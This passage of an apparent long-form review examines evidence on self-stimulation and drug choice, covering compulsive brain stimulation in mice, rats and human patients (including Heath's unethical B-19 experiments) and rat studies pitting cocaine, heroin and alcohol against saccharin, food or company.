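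Pascoli and colleagues suggest that directly stimulating dopamine neurons may be much more addictive than any drug, because drugs also act on other parts of the brain. This is possible, but the experiment compared only one strength of light with one dose of cocaine, and a larger dose might have reduced the difference.

*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller share of persistent mice than the 2015 experiment. Before the researchers intervened in the animals' brains, 6 of 20 mice in one group and 12 of 24 in another kept stimulating themselves despite the shock. The shock had the same strength and length as in 2015, but the mice poked their noses into a hole for three seconds of light, and the researchers classified them differently. The share of mice that persist is therefore unlikely to be a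 fixed property of mice.

The mice that persisted through the shocks didn't seem to want the stimulation more than those that stopped. Both research groups increased the work required for each stimulation until the mouse gave up, and the mice that had persisted didn't work significantly harder than the others. They didn't seem to feel less pain either, judging by how quickly they reacted to heat.

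Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps animals detect and escape threats. It responded less to the shock in mice that persisted. When they quietened it with a drug in the group of 20, the number that persisted rose from 6 to 16. When they made it more active in the group of 24, the number fell from 12 to 7, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. Neither treatment changed how much the mice stimulated themselves when there was no shock.

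The orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps weigh options, has the opposite effect. In the 2015 experiment by Pascoli and colleagues, only 5 of 16 mice persisted while a drug quietened this region, but 14 of the same mice persisted later without the drug. The test with the drug always came first, so practice may account for part of the difference. *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018) reports stronger evidence. Strengthening the connections from this region to the dorsal striatum made mice that had given up pressing start again compulsively, and weakening them in mice that had persisted stopped the compulsive pressing.

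A mouse that keeps taking shocks for stimulation doesn't necessarily value the stimulation more than a mouse that stops. The shocks may have less influence on the first mouse's behavior. This makes it harder to infer how much an animal wants its reward signal from what it gives up, because the animal may be undervaluing what it loses.

The attraction of a painful object can also depend on stimulation at that moment. *Wanting what hurts* reports that the rats described earlier, which kept touching a shock rod while light stimulated their amygdala, touched it only about 22 percent as often almost immediately after the light stopped. Mice that have stimulated their dopamine neurons can stay interested for longer. A month after their last session, Pascoli and colleagues' mice still pressed the lever often when it produced only the cue light.

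An alternative reward makes mice less willing to accept shocks. When Pascoli and colleagues added a risk of shock to the strong stimulation in 2026, 18 of the 27 mice that had preferred it to fat switched to fat, and the other nine kept choosing the stimulation. The researchers also tested a larger number of mice with only the stimulation lever. Of the mice that had chosen stimulation over fat despite the risk, 86 percent persisted here too. But about 10 to 15 percent of the mice that persisted with only the stimulation lever had chosen fat when it was available.

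## What people did with electrodes in their own brains

Unlike mice that keep taking shocks for stimulation, people with electrodes in their brains can describe what the current feels like, and doctors have let a few of them control it themselves. Most of these patients were seriously ill, and nobody set out to measure what they would give up for stimulation. The earliest reports also come from a research programme with serious ethical and scientific faults.

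### Robert Heath's patients

In 1950, physicians at Tulane University in New Orleans, led by the psychiatrist Robert Heath, began to implant electrodes in patients' brains, at first to treat schizophrenia. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) covers three decades of the work and about 100 patients. Journalists and scientists mostly praised the programme until the early 1970s, when public criticism began. *The man who fried gay people's brains* (Colvile, 2016) quotes Baumeister's judgement that the experiments were "dubious and precarious" even by the standards of their time. Baumeister adds that some of what Heath did couldn't conceivably have been for the patient's benefit.

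Heath gave some patients a box with a button that sent current to their own electrodes. He described two of these patients in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) and concluded that patients will press the button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy, a history of drug use and repeated hospital stays for suicidal depression. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath set out to treat his depression and to change his sexual orientation. Trying to change his orientation was wrong, and psychiatry has since abandoned that aim, but American psychiatry then classed homosexuality as a disorder and few of Heath's contemporaries objected.

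Accounts differ on how B-19 came to take part. A journalist suggested in 1974 that he had accepted the "cure" in exchange for leniency over the drug charge. John Goethe, who worked with Heath, told Colvile that B-19 had asked for help with his sexuality. Either way, he was in custody and under psychiatric care, which put him in a poor position to refuse.

Heath let B-19 use the button for limited periods. In one three-hour session, B-19 stimulated the septal region of his brain 1,500 times, or about once every seven seconds. On two other occasions he did so 1,200 and 900 times. Heath wrote that B-19 protested each time the staff took the device away, and proto.life's *The shocking thing about the brain* (2018) quotes Heath's description of him "pleading to self-stimulate just a few more times". B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth towards other people and sexual arousal.

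B-19 clearly went back to the stimulation, but the sessions offered him nothing else that he valued, so we can't tell what he would have given up for it. He also stimulated himself much less often than Olds's rats with hypothalamic electrodes did.

Heath tried to change B-19's sexual orientation by pairing women with the brain stimulation, so that he would come to desire them. Heath paid a woman $50 to have sex with B-19 while the researchers, who this time controlled the stimulation themselves, recorded his brain waves and stimulated him a few times. Amygdala stimulation later drew rats to a shock rod in much the same way.

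Heath claimed the treatment worked. He reported that B-19 went on to have a ten-month relationship with a married woman, and said in a 1972 interview that his patient was now exclusively heterosexual. But his own paper mentioned two later encounters with men, which it attributed to a need for money. Goethe, who knew B-19 afterwards, remembered him as unhappy about many things and not much interested in sex with anyone. The current may have aroused him at the time, but there is no good evidence that it changed who he was attracted to.

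### What B-19 felt

Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, argue that most electrodes like B-19's probably produced "wanting" without much pleasure, though many textbooks describe them as pleasure electrodes. They point out that the descriptions of B-19's pleasure come from Heath, who never quoted him as saying that the current felt good. The stimulation made B-19 want to press the button more, but it also made him want sex more and never took the place of it.

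An experiment with rats led Berridge to this suspicion. In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein found that electrical current in the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat at least four times as much as usual. But the rats didn't lick their lips more at sweet tastes, and some gaped and shook their heads as if the sugar were bitter.

Berridge and Kringelbach also cite patients whom Thomas Schlaepfer and his colleagues treated for depression with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, close to where B-19's had been. These patients reported no pleasure from the current and usually couldn't tell whether it was on. One remarked during stimulation that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he visited it the day after the operation. Another said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed twelve years earlier.

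These reports do sound more like new desires than like pleasure. But they are weak evidence about B-19, who pleaded for more stimulation. A man who couldn't tell whether his electrode was on would be unlikely to do that, so either the current did something different in his brain or he had some other reason to plead.

Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, report that B-19 described feeling pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence from the stimulation, and that they could see these effects in his behaviour. Relaxation is hard to explain as a form of wanting. The lack of a direct quotation from B-19 is only weak evidence against pleasure, since Heath may simply have paraphrased him. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that people can mistake strong "wanting" for pleasure because it resembles eager anticipation. That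 may happen, but it allows them to explain away almost any report of pleasure, so testing their view would require some measure other than what the patient says.

Some electrodes do seem to give pleasure. In Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, Kringelbach and Berridge describe a patient of theirs, an amputee with pain in his missing limb. Stimulating his brain stem relieved the pain and also gave him deep pleasure. They leave open whether any of the classic electrodes gave pleasure too.

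A more damaging possibility is that many of the patients pressed only because they thought Heath wanted them to. Valenstein, who had criticized Heath in a 1973 book for working without controls and reading what he wanted into his data, told Colvile that some people had said this to him. Something similar had happened before, when Heath believed he had found a substance in the blood that caused schizophrenia. People who received it from him behaved strangely, but one of his colleagues recalled that nothing happened when other doctors gave it.

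If B-19 pressed to please Heath, his 1,500 presses are evidence about Heath's influence, not about reward signals. His protests fit this explanation less well, because a patient trying to please his doctor would presumably hand the device back without protest. He most likely did want more of the current, but we can't tell from Heath's publications whether he enjoyed it. Heath filmed many of his sessions, and the films might help, but Tulane no longer lets researchers see its archive.

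### A woman who could stimulate herself all day

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes the clearest case of a person giving things up for stimulation, which was unrelated to Heath's work. To treat a 48-year-old woman's chronic pain, doctors had implanted an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, a relay for sensation deep in the brain. She controlled the stimulator herself, including the strength of the current.

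Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* quotes the case report. Soon after the operation, the patient noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. They were strongest when she ran the current continuously at 75 percent of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength, though she never reached orgasm this way. She kept stimulating herself despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At the worst point, she did it all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current.

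During stimulation, she lost feeling and some strength on the left side of her body, and her verbal abilities declined. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, drank too much water and became almost completely inactive.

She first reached the signal as a side effect of treatment for pain, without seeking it. We would expect people to typically reach it this way if contact itself changes what they want. Her later behavior also fits that view, since she came to put the current ahead of her family and her health. The two rats that could adjust their own current kept it within bounds, but she tried to push hers past the device's limit.

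At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. Alcoholics who take disulfiram also restrict themselves in this way, and Byrnes describes them as protecting values they already had. Perhaps some of her earlier values had survived but were too weak to keep her from using the stimulator while she could think about it. But by then the stimulation also made her anxious, so she might have made the same request even if she cared only about how she felt.

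Her pain also complicates the case. She must have used the electrode partly for the pain relief it was meant to give, and nobody can tell how much of her use was for that. But pain relief doesn't explain why she sought out the settings that made the erotic sensations strongest.

Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One patient is enough to show that this can happen. To learn how often it happens, we would need to know how many other people had a similar electrode and dial and used them as their doctors intended, but nobody writes case reports about those people.

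### A request to be a little happier

In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues described a patient who asked for more current than he needed. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* tells the story. The man was 33 and had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had already helped him. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

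| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he felt an ecstasy that was almost out of control. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, where his happiness and anxiety were both close to normal and the battery would last longer. The next day, before going home, he asked whether Synofzik could turn the voltage up. He said he felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the weeks to come.

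Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people need room for their mood to rise and fall. The man accepted this and went home at 3 volts. He soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him. Lone Frank, who wrote the *Nautilus* article, wonders whether the man found a more obliging doctor.

He asked for more only a day after he first felt the stronger current, which could be an early sign of addiction, but he could also have wanted it for the relief alone. He had lived with severe anxiety for years, and 4 volts removed it completely. He also turned down the highest setting and politely asked for a small increase rather than tampering with the device. The case does count against the idea that stimulation in this part of the brain can produce only "wanting", because he described intense happiness while the current was on.

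Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist who pioneered this treatment for mental illness, has described a similar request. A young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder suddenly felt very happy at one setting, although her compulsions were no better, and asked him to leave it unchanged. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints rather than make her happy, and switched it off.

In both cases the patient wanted the current but the doctor controlled it, so we don't know what either patient would have done with a dial at home, or what they would have neglected in order to use it.

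### Patients treated today

Deep brain stimulation is now a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease and an experimental one for depression. An implanted battery usually supplies the current continuously, at settings a doctor has chosen. Reports of compulsive use like that of Portenoy's patient are rare, though according to proto.life, some people treated for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder have also pleaded for more stimulation.

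The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats depression by stimulating a small area of cortex behind the eyes that tends to be overactive in depressed people. Her team tested the electrode in their first patient in 2003. Stimulation through the lowest contact had no effect, even at 9 volts. When they applied 6 volts to the next contact, half a millimetre higher, the woman suddenly felt a great calm, which she compared to noticing the first shoots of spring. The feeling disappeared when they turned the current off. Other patients had similar moments, but Mayberg told *Nautilus* that the lasting improvement came gradually over months and had nothing to do with euphoria.

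Another of Mayberg's patients, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home after the operation and waited for the electrodes to make her feel drunk or euphoric. Mayberg had to explain that they wouldn't. The woman had never felt this from an electrode, but she knew intoxication well from alcohol, so she isn't an example of a learner who seeks its reward signal before any contact with it.

Schlaepfer and the surgeon Volker Coenen treat depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, which sounds much riskier because most of the rats that starved themselves had their electrodes there. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) report in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* that several teams have seen strong and immediate relief in a substantial share of patients. In some, the depression returned soon after the current stopped and lifted again when stimulation resumed. But longer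 randomized trials haven't shown a clear difference between real and sham stimulation, so patients' expectations may account for some of the benefit.

Schlaepfer told *Nautilus* that none of these patients had become even mildly manic. When the team turned the current up too high, the worst reaction was a tingling feeling, as if the patient had drunk too much coffee. If current in this bundle always created a craving, these patients should have asked for more. The comparison with rats is uncertain, though, because researchers still disagree about which human fibres correspond to the rat's bundle.

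Parkinson's patients can sometimes adjust the current at home, within limits. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* reviews the records of 82 patients in San Francisco and finds that stimulation had caused an abnormally elevated or irritable mood in nine of them (11 percent). All 82 had seen the clinic's psychiatrist, so the share among all patients with electrodes is probably lower. The review describes five of the nine in detail.

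One of the five turned up his own current for short periods, usually before exercise, and became impulsive and irritable for ten or fifteen minutes. He had earlier taken his Parkinson's drugs compulsively and was again taking far more than prescribed. Another raised his current without asking after his doctors had lowered it, and he began to talk fast and take on too much. The lower setting hadn't controlled his movements well enough, which could by itself explain why he raised it. A third became so short-tempered that he punched his computer screen. None of the five appears to have used the current for its effect on mood.

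One Parkinson's patient apparently enjoyed the stimulation for its own sake. Mind Hacks mentions a man in a 2005 case report who found that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, which he came to like quite a lot.

Stimulation can also increase desires for other things, as Parkinson's drugs do. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a woman who behaved as if she were in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people when doctors first switched on her electrode. She later went on buying sprees. With continued stimulation, she became tense and hostile and believed her sons were plotting to take her money.

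Some doctors now stimulate reward regions in the hope of reducing addiction. *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* mentions a woman who had electrodes in her nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. The treatment also seemed to help her stop smoking and lose weight. It was unclear whether the current caused either change, but the case encouraged a trial in eight people addicted to heroin. *Rewiring reward in addiction*, a systematic review, describes the aim as changing the circuits behind craving and compulsive drug seeking in patients whom other treatments have not helped. If this works, stimulating a reward region can make people pursue a reward less, as well as more.

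### Why compulsive use seems to be rare

The simplest explanation is that most patients have no button. A current that runs all day doesn't follow one action more than another, so it can't strengthen any one of them. Suppose it adds 1 to the reward in every period, whatever the patient does. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of every option rises by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An evening with friends goes from 5 to 15 and an evening alone from 2 to 12. The difference is still 3, so the patient has no reason to behave differently. When the current comes only after a press, it adds value only to pressing.

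Rossi and Stutz's rats fit this, since they stopped neglecting food when the current came from a tape. Portenoy's patient and B-19 both had a button, as the calculation would suggest. But a patient without a button who notices what the current does can still try to get more by asking, and the man in Tübingen had to persuade Synofzik to increase it.

The calculation also assumes that the current acts as a reward. If it acted on the prediction error instead, continuous current could keep raising the value of whatever the patient was doing. This might produce behavior like the woman's shopping, although nobody has shown that this is what happened to her.

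Control over the stimulation can't fully explain compulsive use, because some of the Parkinson's patients could turn up their own current and didn't become compulsive. The site probably matters, but it doesn't reliably predict how patients responded. Portenoy's patient had her electrode in a part of the thalamus that handles touch and pain, far from the usual targets for reward. Stimulation in or near the nucleus accumbens led to B-19's 1,500 presses and the rapture in Tübingen, but another group of patients stimulated there couldn't tell whether the current was on.

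Settings seem to explain some of that spread, since a difference of one volt separated a normal mood from a rating of 10 in the same man. The timing of the current may matter too. Portenoy's patient added bursts, and the man with the morphine-like feeling got it by switching his device on and off. Like the mice that held the lever for shorter and shorter periods, these people may have been responding mainly to the onset of stimulation, which is rare with a device that runs all day. Treatments that work slowly should be safer for a related reason, since an improvement that builds over months can't easily strengthen any particular act that led to it. This explanation doesn't cover the patients with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, though, because their relief came quickly.

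Compulsive use seems rare, but that is a loose estimate. If none of 82 patients had used a stimulator compulsively, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, a group of 82 would contain no cases about one time in twenty (0.964^82 ≈ 0.05). Most of today's patients also have no opportunity to become compulsive users, and doctors who refuse requests for more current never find out what would have followed. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to give the same patients the same current both with and without a button, which would be hard to justify after what happened to Portenoy's patient.

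## Whether animals choose drugs over other rewards

In the early 1960s, several laboratories let opiate-dependent rats and monkeys inject morphine into their own veins, and the animals did so repeatedly. Johanson and Balster (1978) report that later work found the same in animals that weren't dependent, and with stimulants, barbiturates and alcohol as well as opiates. A drug taken this way gives an animal direct access to its reward signal, much as an electrode does. But in most of these experiments, the animal had little to do besides press a lever for the drug.

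### A cage with a drug lever

In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise, at Concordia University in Montreal, let 23 rats inject themselves through catheters in the jugular vein, one group with cocaine and the other with heroin. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, 90 percent of the cocaine rats died within a month, compared with 36 percent of the heroin rats. The heroin rats kept their weight and went on grooming, while the cocaine rats tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47 percent of their weight.

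The experiment showed that cocaine is dangerous, though each percentage comes from only about a dozen rats. It is weaker evidence of how much the rats valued the drug. Cocaine suppresses appetite, so a rat that wasted away may not have been giving up food it wanted. The experimenters also didn't offer the rats an alternative reward. Ahmed, Lenoir and Guillem (2013), in *Neurobiology of addiction versus drug use driven by lack of choice*, object that addiction is a disturbance of normal choice, and that taking a drug when there is nothing else to choose is an expected response to the situation.

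### Sweet water against cocaine

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. Eight times a day, at ten-minute intervals, a rat could press one lever for a 0.25-milligram injection of cocaine or another for 20 seconds of access to the sweetened water. Pressing either lever made both retract. Before these choices, the rat could try each lever twice, separately from the other, so it had recent experience of both rewards. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and most had never had cocaine or a sweetener before the experiment.

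Of these rats, 94 percent preferred the saccharin. The main group of 43 showed a reliable preference for it by the second day. Cocaine was also rewarding, since rats chose it over plain water, but they learned its value slowly. When only the cocaine lever delivered anything, rats took until the eleventh day to reliably prefer it to the other lever.

The researchers tried several ways to reverse the preference for saccharin over cocaine. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, did not change the preference. Cocaine takes about six seconds to act, so they also delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, which reduced the preference only slightly. Requiring eight lever presses instead of two for each reward made the preference stronger.

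Heavy past use made little difference either. Eleven rats could take cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their daily intake rose from about 7 milligrams to 26. After ten days of choosing between cocaine and saccharin, none preferred cocaine. Another 24 rats first learned to prefer the cocaine lever while it was the only one that worked, and most of them switched once the other lever delivered saccharin. Rats that had spent the previous hour injecting cocaine also switched to saccharin when it became available.

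Lenoir and colleagues also pooled measurements from 18 papers and found that cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum much more than sweet solutions do. If rats simply chose whatever released the most dopamine, they should have chosen cocaine over saccharin. Perhaps the cells that receive the dopamine respond less when there is so much of it, or sweetness acts through the brain's own opioids. Stress may also have put the rats off cocaine, since cocaine activates stress pathways and the rats took 48 seconds on average to try the cocaine lever but only 6 to try the saccharin lever. But stress can't be the whole explanation, because the heavy users were no longer significantly slower to try cocaine and still preferred saccharin.

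### Eight times the price

Rats may work harder for a drug than for another reward and still choose the other reward. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010) offered 29 rats cocaine and saccharin on separate days, and required three more presses after each reward. The rats made about twice as many presses for a single reward of cocaine as for one of saccharin before they gave up. But when the same rats had to choose between the two, only five preferred cocaine. They worked harder for cocaine partly because it is a stimulant, and the accumulating doses themselves increase pressing. With a ten-minute pause after every reward, rats worked about equally hard for both.

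The researchers then kept cocaine at two presses and raised the number of presses required for saccharin until the rats chose each equally often. This happened when saccharin required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. When it required 16 times as many, 10 of 11 rats had switched to cocaine. Diluting the saccharin had a similar effect, and the rats valued saccharin at 1/125 of its usual strength about as much as cocaine.

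Cantin and colleagues also reviewed five years of their laboratory's choice experiments. Only 16 of 184 rats had preferred cocaine, and the share stayed below 15 percent even among those that had taken the most cocaine. The rats that preferred cocaine still liked saccharin enough to drink as much of it as other rats did when nothing else was on offer. Three of them still preferred cocaine when they were kept hungry and offered sugar instead of saccharin. Among eight hungry rats that didn't prefer cocaine, sugar was worth almost twice as much as saccharin had been.

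### Company as the alternative

Marco Venniro and colleagues at NIDA let rats choose between a lever that injected a drug and one that opened a door to another rat. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) reports that the rats chose the companion more than 90 percent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine and showing behaviour that resembled addiction. *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018) reports that the preference held regardless of drug, dose, sex or housing. It weakened when access to the companion was delayed or came with punishment.

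Company also affected how much rats sought the drug after they stopped taking it. When experimenters took methamphetamine away, rats pressed for it more after two weeks than on the first day. Presses in half an hour rose from about 25 to 38 in females and from 15 to 35 in males. Rats that had given up the drug for company pressed about 20 times on both occasions. So drug seeking doesn't always increase during abstinence, and whether it does may depend on what the animal does instead of taking the drug.

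In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Bruce Alexander argued from the experiments now known as Rat Park that rats took opiates because they were isolated. *Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine* (Bozarth, Murray and Wise, 1989) describes his set-up. He kept 16 to 22 rats together in an enclosure of 8.8 square metres and others alone in ordinary cages, and offered them all a sweetened morphine solution. The isolated rats drank significant amounts, while the grouped rats drank very little. But a dominant rat in the group might have kept the others away from the drinking tube.

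Bozarth and colleagues therefore housed rats alone or in groups of ten, then tested each rat alone with a lever that delivered drug injections. The isolated rats took more heroin in the second, third and fourth weeks, but the difference was gone by the fifth. Housing made no difference to how much cocaine they took. The study shows that living with others doesn't stop a rat from learning to take heroin, though it wasn't a close copy of Rat Park, since each grouped rat had about a tenth of the space. Venniro's rats, unlike Bozarth's, could have company at the same moment they could have the drug, and that seems to matter more than how a rat is housed.

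### When the drug wins

Alcohol gave the opposite result. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022) found that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. In a second experiment, long isolation more than doubled how often rats pressed for company, yet every rat still preferred alcohol. The isolated rats divided their choices equally only when alcohol required 28 presses and company required two. These rats weren't unusually fond of alcohol, because when the same laboratory screened more than 600 rats, only about 15 percent chose alcohol over saccharin.

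Rats are more likely to prefer heroin to saccharin than they are to prefer cocaine to saccharin. Lenoir's laboratory repeated the saccharin test with heroin in *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013). The share of rats that preferred heroin rose with past use, from 11 percent to 51 percent, and the increase after long access persisted once the rats had recovered from acute withdrawal.

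Heinsbroek, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *A common limiter circuit for opioid choice and relapse*, compared heroin with food. As getting the same amount of each took more work, 27 rats worked much harder to maintain their intake of heroin than of food. But when rats had to choose between the two, they took heroin only about half the time on average, and how hard a rat had worked to maintain its heroin intake didn't predict what it chose.

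| Drug | Alternative | Rats that preferred the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | Saccharin | 16 of 184 |
| Alcohol | Saccharin | about 15% |
| Alcohol | A cagemate | 28 of 32 |
| Heroin, little past use | Saccharin | 11% |
| Heroin, heaviest past use | Saccharin | 51% |
| Heroin | Food | 11 of 24 (6 preferred food) |

### Prices, budgets and habits

Kearns (2025), in *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice*, uses economics to explain why the results vary so much. For any reward, researchers can measure how much an animal takes at each price. A standard formula for this demand curve is

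log Q = log Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1)

Here Q is the amount the animal takes at price C, and Q₀ is what it would take if the reward were free. α sets how quickly demand falls as the price rises, and k sets the range over which it can fall. In the experiment by Heinsbroek and colleagues, heroin had a lower Q₀ than food but also a lower α. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 2, food has Q₀ = 100 and α = 0.0004, and heroin has Q₀ = 20 and α = 0.0002.

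| Presses for each reward | Food rewards taken | Heroin doses taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 20 |
| 10 | 22 | 17 |
| 20 | 8 | 14 |
| 50 | 2 | 9 |

This rat takes more food when both rewards require little work and more heroin when both require a lot, so its preference depends on how much work is required.

Demand curves can sometimes predict choices. Kearns describes an experiment by Schwartz and colleagues in which rats with only one reward available at a time took about 14 doses of heroin or 50 of saccharin when each took one press. If they took the same amounts when both were available, heroin would make up 14 of 64 rewards, or 22 percent. The actual figure was about 30 percent. When saccharin took 32 presses and heroin still took one, the rats took only about 6 saccharin rewards. That predicts 14 of 20 rewards, or 70 percent, would be heroin, which is roughly what they chose. Yet over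 90 percent of their presses were for saccharin, up from about 70 percent, so whether their preference shifted toward heroin depends on whether it is measured by rewards or by effort.

The number of choices also matters. In a 1980 experiment, baboons that could choose every two minutes took about 80 doses of heroin and 80 portions of food a day. When the experimenters made them wait up to 12 minutes between choices, the baboons gave up much of the heroin but little of the food. Venniro's rats also had few choices, sometimes only 15 in a session, so taking a dose of heroin meant giving up one of a small number of meetings. Kearns suggests this may help explain why they abstained. Rewards available later have a less consistent effect. Free saccharin after the session made rats choose more cocaine during it, but free cocaine afterwards did not make them choose less.

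Rewards can also affect each other's value. Rats treat cocaine and the company of other rats as partial substitutes, perhaps because both are stimulating, so they take more of whichever becomes easier to get. Heroin and saccharin are more like complements, and rats try to keep a steady proportion of the two. Vandaele, Cantin and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing under the influence*, found that the setting controls drug choice largely by changing how much the drug affects the value of the other option when the rat chooses. For example, if choices come in quick succession, a rat may still be under the influence of the last dose, which can reduce its appetite for anything sweet.

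Habit is the biggest problem for reading these choices as judgements of value. In other experiments by Vandaele's group, rats that had learned to choose saccharin over cocaine kept doing so after the experimenters had let them drink their fill of it, or had paired it with a drug that made them sick. Rats with free water kept pressing for more water and often didn't drink it. Some of the preference for saccharin may therefore be habit. But habit can't explain how the preference began, since it appeared within two days, and Cantin and colleagues' rats changed their choices within a session as the work required for a reward changed.

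### One shortcut against another

The rats in Lenoir and colleagues' study were choosing between two shortcuts to the reward signal. Saccharin triggers the signal without the calories that normally come with sweetness, although it works through the tongue and so is a less direct route than a drug injection. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary rewards beat artificial ones.

Lenoir and colleagues got the same result with sugar, which contains calories, but this is weak evidence that the rats chose it for the calories. If a rat drank as much sugar water as it had saccharin, about 0.3 millilitres at a time, it got roughly 0.05 kilocalories per choice, which is almost nothing to an animal with free food in its cage. The researchers suggest that intense sweetness acts as a superstimulus.

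Company is a better test, because the rat behind the door is a real rat. Venniro's results show that rats can prefer an ordinary outcome to heroin and methamphetamine. They don't always, since alcohol was chosen over company, and heroin about as often as food. Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge that most monkeys in earlier studies chose high doses of cocaine over dry food, some of them despite severe weight loss. They note that the food was seldom very sweet and in some studies required ten times as many presses. But in one study that offered the two on equal terms, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a sugar pellet.

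### The majority that refused

If learners pursue their reward signal, a rat that turns down cocaine for saccharin must be getting more signal from the saccharin. This is possible, and social contact also acts on the reward system. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, rats stimulated themselves when doing so activated the neurons that had responded to young companions. But nobody can confirm the explanation without a measure of the signal other than the choice itself, and the obvious measure, the amount of dopamine, predicts the wrong choice. The rats' choices do rule out the popular idea that a drug must beat other rewards because it acts directly on the brain.

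Rats' choice of saccharin over cocaine does not support the view that values formed earlier hold, because the rats had not learned to value saccharin first. Most of Lenoir and colleagues' rats met saccharin and cocaine on the same day. The 24 rats that had first learned to prefer the cocaine lever mostly abandoned it within ten days. If earlier values held, they would have stayed with it. The rats may have had an inborn taste for sweetness, which is different from a learned value. Rats' choice of company over drugs fits the view better, since rats live with other rats before they meet a drug, but Augier and colleagues' rats had done so too and chose alcohol.

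The cocaine results are the hardest to explain for the view that contact changes what a learner wants. Twelve of Cantin and colleagues' rats had each injected about 1,300 doses, and they still chose cocaine only 10 percent of the time. In the earlier illustration of Redish's formula, a meal is worth 1 and each late dose adds 0.02 to the value of cocaine, so 1,300 doses would add about 26. The rats did become more responsive to cocaine, moving around more after each dose, and with long access they took more and more of it when nothing else was available. Neither change made them prefer it.

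### The minority that didn't

A minority of the rats preferred cocaine anyway, a somewhat smaller share than the 8 of 35 mice that kept taking it despite electric shocks. These rats are the best candidates for addiction, because they gave up something they had been shown to like. It isn't clear that cocaine use caused their preference. If it had, the preference should have become much more common with use, but the rise that Cantin and colleagues found was too small to be statistically reliable. These rats may instead have been vulnerable from the start, and exposure to cocaine revealed it.

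The heroin results are much better evidence that exposure to a drug can create a preference for it. The share of rats that chose heroin over sweet water rose almost fivefold with past use. The experimenters decided which rats got long access, so the increase can't simply reflect rats that already liked heroin more taking more of it. About half of the heaviest users still preferred sweet water.

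## What people do before and after a first encounter with a drug

The rats in the choice experiments encountered each drug because an experimenter arranged it. People usually hear about a drug long before anyone offers it to them, so their behavior can show whether a learner seeks out a direct route to its reward signal once it knows the route exists.

### How many people try drugs

The US government's agency for drug use and mental health, SAMHSA (2026), questioned more than 60,000 people for its 2025 survey. Half of those aged 12 or over had used an illicit drug at some point, but for many of them it was only marijuana. The detailed tables from SAMHSA show how quickly the numbers fall for other drugs:

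| Drug | Share who had ever used it |
|---|---|
| Nicotine or alcohol | 82.0% |
| Marijuana | 46.9% |
| Cocaine | 14.1% |
| LSD | 10.0% |
| Methamphetamine | 5.3% |
| Heroin | 2.2% |

The Australian figures look similar. AIHW's *National Drug Strategy Household Survey* reports that 41 percent of people had used cannabis by 2022–2023, and AIHW's *Use of illicit drugs* puts the figure for cocaine at 13.5 percent.

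Heroin and methamphetamine are at the bottom of this table, though they should be near the top if people went looking for the strongest available reward signal. But both drugs are also illegal, dangerous and harder to find than beer, so patient planners who cared only about reward might produce the same ranking.

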